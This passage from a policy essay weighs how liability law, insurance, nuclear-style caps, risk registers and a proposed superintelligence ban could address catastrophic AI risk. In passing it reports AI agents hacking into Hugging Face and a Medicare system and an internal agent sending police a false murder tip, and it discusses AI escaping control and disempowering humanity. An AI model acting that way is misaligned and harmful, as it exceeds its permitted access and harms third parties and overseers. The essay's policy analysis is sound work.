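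Hugging Face could not claim under the new rules, because they are open only to individuals and cover only products that somebody has put on the market or into service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that the rules cover harm to people but not lost money. If an AI agent empties a customer's account through bad trades, the customer has to rely on the contract or national law.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. She remarked that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

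American politicians are less divided on the principle. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak, because there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user of an AI agent should pay. Anti-hacking law has a similar problem, because prosecutors would have to show intent and it is unclear whose.

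Members of Congress have proposed bills to settle some of these liability questions. A bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

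### When the company cannot pay

As with cyber attack, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year.

But the company's own expected loss is only

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

If a safeguard costing $50 million a year would eliminate the danger, society should want it, but the shareholders would lose money on it.

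In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. He would also let courts award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss, when a model does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic.

In the example above, the company escapes $9.9 trillion of the $10 trillion loss, which is worth $990 million a year. Suppose the same kind of misbehaviour has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a smaller accident that the company can pay for. To make up the difference, a court would have to add

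$990 million / 0.2 = $4.95 billion

to the ordinary damages for each accident. The company would then bear the full expected cost of the danger, and the $50 million safeguard would be a bargain.

This is a clever way to collect for a disaster before it happens, and the break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind. But someone has to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance. The extra damages should be about $50 million if the true chance were one in a million, and $495 billion if it were one in a hundred. A jury can't choose between these figures any better than an economist facing Weitzman's fat tails could.

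American courts also limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the accident had cost its victim $50 million, Weil's award would be 99 times that. Courts or legislators might make an exception for a danger to the general public, but a developer would certainly appeal.

Weil's method also requires a victim who has suffered a loss. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Kahn, the applications were incomplete and the police filter marked the tip as spam. It would be hard to find anyone with damages to claim, even though the incident is the kind of early warning Weil wants developers to pay for.

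Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk sooner, through a premium due before they release a model, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect the safeguards. But insurers can run out of money too. The capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, was well under $1 trillion in 2025, and after NotPetya, insurers excluded the largest cyber attacks from their policies.

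### The nuclear cap

The United States faced the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, most of which the government would pay.

The cap is now about $16 billion. Each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every such reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. For a major accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress decides how to handle costs above the cap. In 2024 it extended the arrangement to 2065.

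The Price-Anderson Act guarantees money to cover a moderate nuclear accident. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the Act also caps liability, so victims and taxpayers would still bear the losses above the cap in a true catastrophe.

Removing the cap might not help much. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, and Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had insurance or similar cover of 120 billion yen when the plant melted down in 2011. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that cover. Tepco could not pay, so the government lent it the money and took control of the company.

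Both countries required a licence to run a reactor, so neither relied on liability alone to prevent meltdowns. People who cite nuclear liability as a precedent for AI sometimes forget the licence requirement, which has no equivalent for AI developers in the United States.

One advantage of the shared levy is that it gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of the others. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when setting premiums. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a similar mutual insurer for the leading AI companies, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. However, it would have only a handful of members, while the nuclear scheme spreads its costs over more than ninety reactors. AI companies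 also use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several members at once.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Leicht complains that liability "doesn't take score". A company cannot reduce its damages by pointing out how many other people its model has helped. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI development to hire a licensed assessor, who would weigh the benefits. The bill's standard, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, is whether safeguards are "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

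Suppose an assessor wants to include human extinction, and values each life at a round $10 million. The loss would be

8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion.

If the model is expected to produce benefits worth $100 billion, the result depends on the chance that it causes extinction:

| Chance of extinction | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 800,000 | $100 billion | Breaks even |
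| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | Fails |

The test has three advantages. A developer can no longer treat a tiny chance of extinction as zero, because even a one-in-a-million chance costs as much as a large company is worth. The test also puts a value on safeguards. At a one-in-100,000 chance, the developer would have to eliminate seven-eighths of the danger to break even, and it would be worth spending hundreds of billions of dollars to do so. Finally, the assessor has to write down a probability that others can criticise.

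But nobody can measure a probability this small. By the rule used earlier for gene-splicing experiments, it would take 2.4 million comparable models, released without a catastrophe, to show that the chance is below one in 800,000. Guesses ranging from one in a thousand to one in a billion, as in the earlier cost-benefit calculation, would put the expected cost anywhere from $80 trillion to $80 million.

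Seemingly minor choices can also reverse the result. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life, the one-in-a-million case has an expected cost of $114 billion and fails. If the assessor counts only the roughly 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, the one-in-100,000 case has an expected cost of $34 billion and passes. Counting future generations would make passing much harder.

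The benefits are also uncertain. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new model may add only a small part of the $100 billion. A developer that pays the assessor will presumably prefer the larger figure.

An assessor could also apply the test without considering extinction at all, since the bill's threshold is just over 50 casualties. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 50 people costs

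0.01 × 50 × $10 million = $5 million,

which is trivial beside $100 billion. Almost any useful model would pass. The word "outweigh" therefore settles very little until someone decides which catastrophes to count and how likely they are.

Failing the test also does not seem to stop a model automatically. The assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide what to do.

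### What courts and recalls can do now

Defenders of product and liability law can fairly say that most of these difficulties come from trying to calculate the cost of extinction, which ordinary law does not need to do. Porcaro argues that American courts already know how to deal with *ultrahazardous* activities, which remain dangerous even when people take care. A company that blasts with explosives, for example, must pay for the windows it breaks. A judge could apply the same rule to an AI developer without deciding whether AI might end the world.

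Lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe, but they work well for near misses that do some damage. The victim can still sue, the developer can still pay, and a court can order the developer to hand over documents. OpenAI already faces a suit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Product law adds remedies that do not require a victim. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model without showing that 50 people might die. A recall would work on most commercial models, which run on the developer's own computers, but it would not reach models the developer keeps for internal use or copies people have already downloaded.

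Precautions against small escapes may also help against large ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the model responsible, delayed some training runs, isolated its test computers more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Someone worried about extinction would have asked for several of the same steps. As with CFCs, the same measures address both harms only while both have the same cause. A developer could learn to stop agents from breaking into other companies without making a much more capable model safe.

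Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot control how people use them. It might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Leicht adds that a developer cannot predict everything an agent will do, so liability for all of it might delay useful products. This objection has merit when a model brings large benefits to people who never pay for it, but when the benefits go mainly to customers, the developer can charge them more to cover the risk, as makers of other dangerous products do.

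The hardest problem for liability is that it can discourage companies from looking for their own safety failures. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If each discovery might cost $5 billion in punitive damages, a developer would have a strong reason not to search. LawAI suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report safety problems receive some protection from penalties. In November a White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Protection from regulators' fines need not stop victims from suing. But if courts adopted the damages Weil proposes, the fines would be the smaller part of what a developer owed, so it would still have a reason not to search its old records.

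## Laws that name catastrophe itself

In the cases so far, officials mostly addressed catastrophic risks through laws about something else. A few legislators and governments have instead named the catastrophe explicitly. The United States passed such a law in 2022, Britain publishes a graded list of national emergencies, and in September 2026 two members of Congress proposed to ban superintelligent AI. These examples come closest to testing what officials can do without recasting a risk to fit an existing category.

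### A law about the end of civilisation

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a large defence bill. The Act's definitions appear in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

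Sancho and Wagner's strangelets would fit these definitions easily, but the Act would have given them nothing to ask a court for. Congress told the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the disaster relief agency, to

1. assess the risks with officials from across the government, and report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that;
2. add an annex to the government's emergency plans on how to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe;
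3. test that strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex; and
4. report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

The law does not require anyone outside the government to do anything differently. The U.S. Code also rules out any "new authority" for the secretary beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

An earlier Senate version, described in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was a little stronger. It would have created a committee led jointly by a senior representative of the president and a FEMA official, and required a separate report on whether the government could keep working. Congress enacted neither provision. But that version, too, would have been only a planning law. The Senate committee found that it would have "no regulatory impact", and the Congressional Budget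 Office did not estimate what it would cost to carry out. The enacted Act provides no money.

By choosing FEMA, Congress also recast the end of civilisation as a problem of disaster relief. The planners must assume that power, water and hospitals have failed, that state governments can barely function and that the army cannot help much. Those assumptions are sensible for a nuclear war or a huge eruption, but they are little help in preventing either. Relief planning also does not apply to human extinction, because there would be no survivors to help.

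### An assessment without a total

The department gave the assessment to a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. It was due in December 2023 and came out about ten months late. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research on six threats:

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear geological record, with gaps |
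| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Engineered or escaped germ | No figure | Little |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

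Congress had asked for an expert estimate of all these risks combined over the next 30 years. The law required numbers for single threats only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", but set no such condition for the combined estimate. Willis and colleagues left that estimate off their list of tasks. They explained that the evidence for many of the probabilities was sparse, and that the six threats arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each disaster might unfold and where someone could intervene.

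A rough sum suggests they were right. On their figures, the chance of a supereruption in 30 years is about 0.2 percent, and the chance of a large asteroid strike is three in a million. If the highest estimate for nuclear war means an 80 percent chance per hundred years, spread evenly, the chance over 30 years is

1 − (1 − 0.8)^0.3 = 38 percent.

Even if every nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe, the total lies somewhere between 0.2 and 38 percent before any guesses about pandemics, climate or AI are added. Nearly all of that range comes from one disputed number. The refusal had a drawback, though, because a budget official cannot tell from a description of how a danger might unfold whether $400 million is too much to spend on it.

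Willis and colleagues could define catastrophe much more broadly than the AI bills do because, as with the antitrust amendments, nobody had to obey their definition. They counted slow harm as catastrophic, and gave the example of AI spreading through critical infrastructure until civilisation fails. They also listed "human disempowerment" among the possible results of AI. Their account therefore recognises the slow handover of a country's tax office and courts to AI as a danger, although it falls outside California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

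They still needed a threshold. One definition they considered, from a paper for the United Nations, starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. They pointed out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and heart disease more than 20 million, so the death toll alone would class ordinary illness as a global catastrophe. They kept the threshold but added measures of damage to ecosystems, societies and what people are able to do with their lives.

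The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary published two weeks after the assessment, credited it with "some important" conclusions. The assessment's finding on AI is the most awkward for an agency to act on. Willis and colleagues listed several ways to prevent an AI disaster, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The Act requires FEMA to plan the response to such a disaster, but they wrote that response and recovery were "not applicable" because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

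### An annex with no deadline

The Act sets no date for the annex. The exercise is due a year after the annex, and the final report a year after the exercise, so the department can put off the annex indefinitely without missing a deadline. By late 2026, no annex or exercise under the Act seems to have become public. The Act also gives no power to regulate.

The duty to report has survived. PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, a copy of the provision updated in September 2026, still gives the ten-year cycle, so the next assessment is due in December 2033. A review every ten years is frequent enough for supervolcanoes but far too slow for AI, where the official assessment predates the break-in at Hugging Face by almost two years. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, review the science every four years.

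The Act produced one useful report but no authority or new money. It named a responsible department, but only for assessment and planning. In its favor, it cost little and did not displace anything better, since no bill with real powers over all these threats was close to passing in 2022.

### How Britain grades its emergencies

Since 2008, the British government has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks. A government department is responsible for each one, so Britain has assigned responsibility more fully than the American Act did.

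For each risk, officials and outside experts write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst version they consider plausible after they have discarded highly unlikely ones. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen, over five years for accidents and natural disasters and two years for attacks. Then they score its effects on health, the economy, public services and so on, and combine the scores. The 2023 scales for likelihood and deaths were:

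| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2 percent | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 percent | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 percent | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5 to 25 percent | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25 percent | Over 1,000 |

This works well for floods and train crashes, but less well for catastrophes, because the lowest band for likelihood and the highest band for deaths are both open-ended. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 60 million deaths both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, although the first means two expected deaths and the second means 60,000.

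The 2023 pandemic entry assumed that half the population would catch a respiratory disease and that 2.5 percent of them would die, or about 840,000 people. If an engineered germ infected as many people but killed 30 percent of them, the fatality rate of smallpox, the toll would be about 10 million. Both tolls would score 5 for deaths, so the grid would not show readers that planners had left out a scenario twelve times worse. A hospital that prepared for the published scenario would be unprepared for the larger one.

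Choosing a single scenario has already misled planners. Britain's 2017 risk register listed pandemic flu as causing up to 750,000 deaths and, in a separate entry, new infectious diseases as causing up to 100. COVID-19 belonged to the second entry and killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The government had spent over £400 million on Tamiflu, a flu drug that does not work against coronaviruses. In July 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. It also criticised officials for planning to cope with the worst case rather than prevent it.

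The register also excludes slow risks, because it is a list of events. The 2023 edition mentioned AI only in a short passage on *chronic* risks, which wear a country down over time, and gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of the harm. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, including AI. The slow handover fits this category, and no American bill on frontier AI has a category that fits it. But the grid leaves out chronic risks, and the analysis gives no official any power over them.

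British ministers announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in April 2023, months before the publication of the edition of the national risk register that included the AI passage. A risk evidently did not have to be on the register to get a budget. Being listed may still help with more ordinary risks, since a 2004 law requires local emergency services to assess risks and plan for them, and they use the register as a guide.

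### One office or many

In 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks found the British system too secretive and too weak on unlikely disasters. It wanted an independent office for preparedness under a chief risk officer. The government instead kept responsibility with the departments and appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office.

The case against a general catastrophe office is that it would duplicate work specialists already do better. In the United States, NASA tracks asteroids, the Geological Survey watches volcanoes and the health department prepares for epidemics. There was a similar dispute over the White House's global health security office, which the first Trump administration merged in 2018 with offices that dealt with weapons. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged office, argued in 2020 that the separate offices had plainly overlapped. Beth Cameron, who had run the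 health office, answered that the merger left nobody in the White House with pandemics as their main job. COVID-19 did not settle the dispute, because some of the worst early failures, such as the faulty test kits, happened at the CDC.

Asteroids are the best evidence for the specialists. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the nearby asteroids and comets at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin, but its yearly spending on asteroid and comet hazards grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $150 million in 2019, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Officials did not have to present the danger as a different kind of problem. Funding probably grew partly because a meteor injured more than a thousand people in Russia in 2013, and partly because astronomers can count asteroids, which gives NASA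 a measure of success that closely tracks the danger. An office responsible for AI could not yet measure its success this way, because nobody can count the ways an AI system might escape.

Specialists do leave gaps between them. A supereruption could cool the planet for up to three years, and smoke from a nuclear war might do the same. One plan for feeding people after failed harvests would serve for both, but neither the Geological Survey nor the nuclear weapons laboratories would normally write that plan. This seems to me the best argument for a general office, and it supports a small one that handles shared consequences and leaves the study of volcanoes to geologists.

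### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to go much further than assessment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The second definition describes the feared outcome directly, without listing weapons or specifying a number of casualties.

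The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, much as drug companies do before selling a medicine. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

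Sanders argues that a machine smarter than people might act outside their control, and that it doesn't take a genius to see the case for slowing down. Several employees of AI companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argues more cautiously that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". People can accept his argument if they agree that the stakes are too high to gamble with, without estimating the probability of disaster. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders also cited the attack on Hugging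 Face.

A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, because inspectors might not be able to confiscate a system that can already overthrow a government. Sanders and Casar therefore also prohibit systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they list six.

### Traits that models already have

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Del Schlangen objects that the traits listed in the bill describe AI already in use. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. The bill would ban developing,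 funding, deploying or possessing a system with even one listed trait, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

The objection looks right about the wording. "Automate" could even cover much older software, since programs that search for better neural network designs have existed for about a decade. The sponsors describe a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on all other advanced systems. They might answer that they do want to stop the leading companies, at least for a time, but the pause is meant to do that. If every leading model already has a forbidden trait, the permanent ban covers those models too, and the new department would have few advanced systems left to approve.

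The sponsors could fix this by setting a level for each trait, such as how much a system speeds up research or which computers it can break into. They would then be relying on thresholds and proxies again, and testers already measure hacking and research speed. Even a bill that names the disempowerment of humanity has to be enforced through a list of abilities, much as the select agent rules are enforced through a list of germs. Still, the bill's list is more closely related to loss of control than a casualty count is.

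The bill would supply everything the 2022 Act lacks, including criminal penalties and a cabinet department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the bill's release on 23 September, amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. But Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules, and it had not become law by early December. It will expire with that Congress on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Congress last created a cabinet department, Homeland Security, in 2002, after terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people.

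In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses that term once and never defines it. A definition will be hard to write because companies already use AI to help develop AI. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Engineers still direct that work, so Casar would have to decide how much of it AI may do before the company breaks the law.
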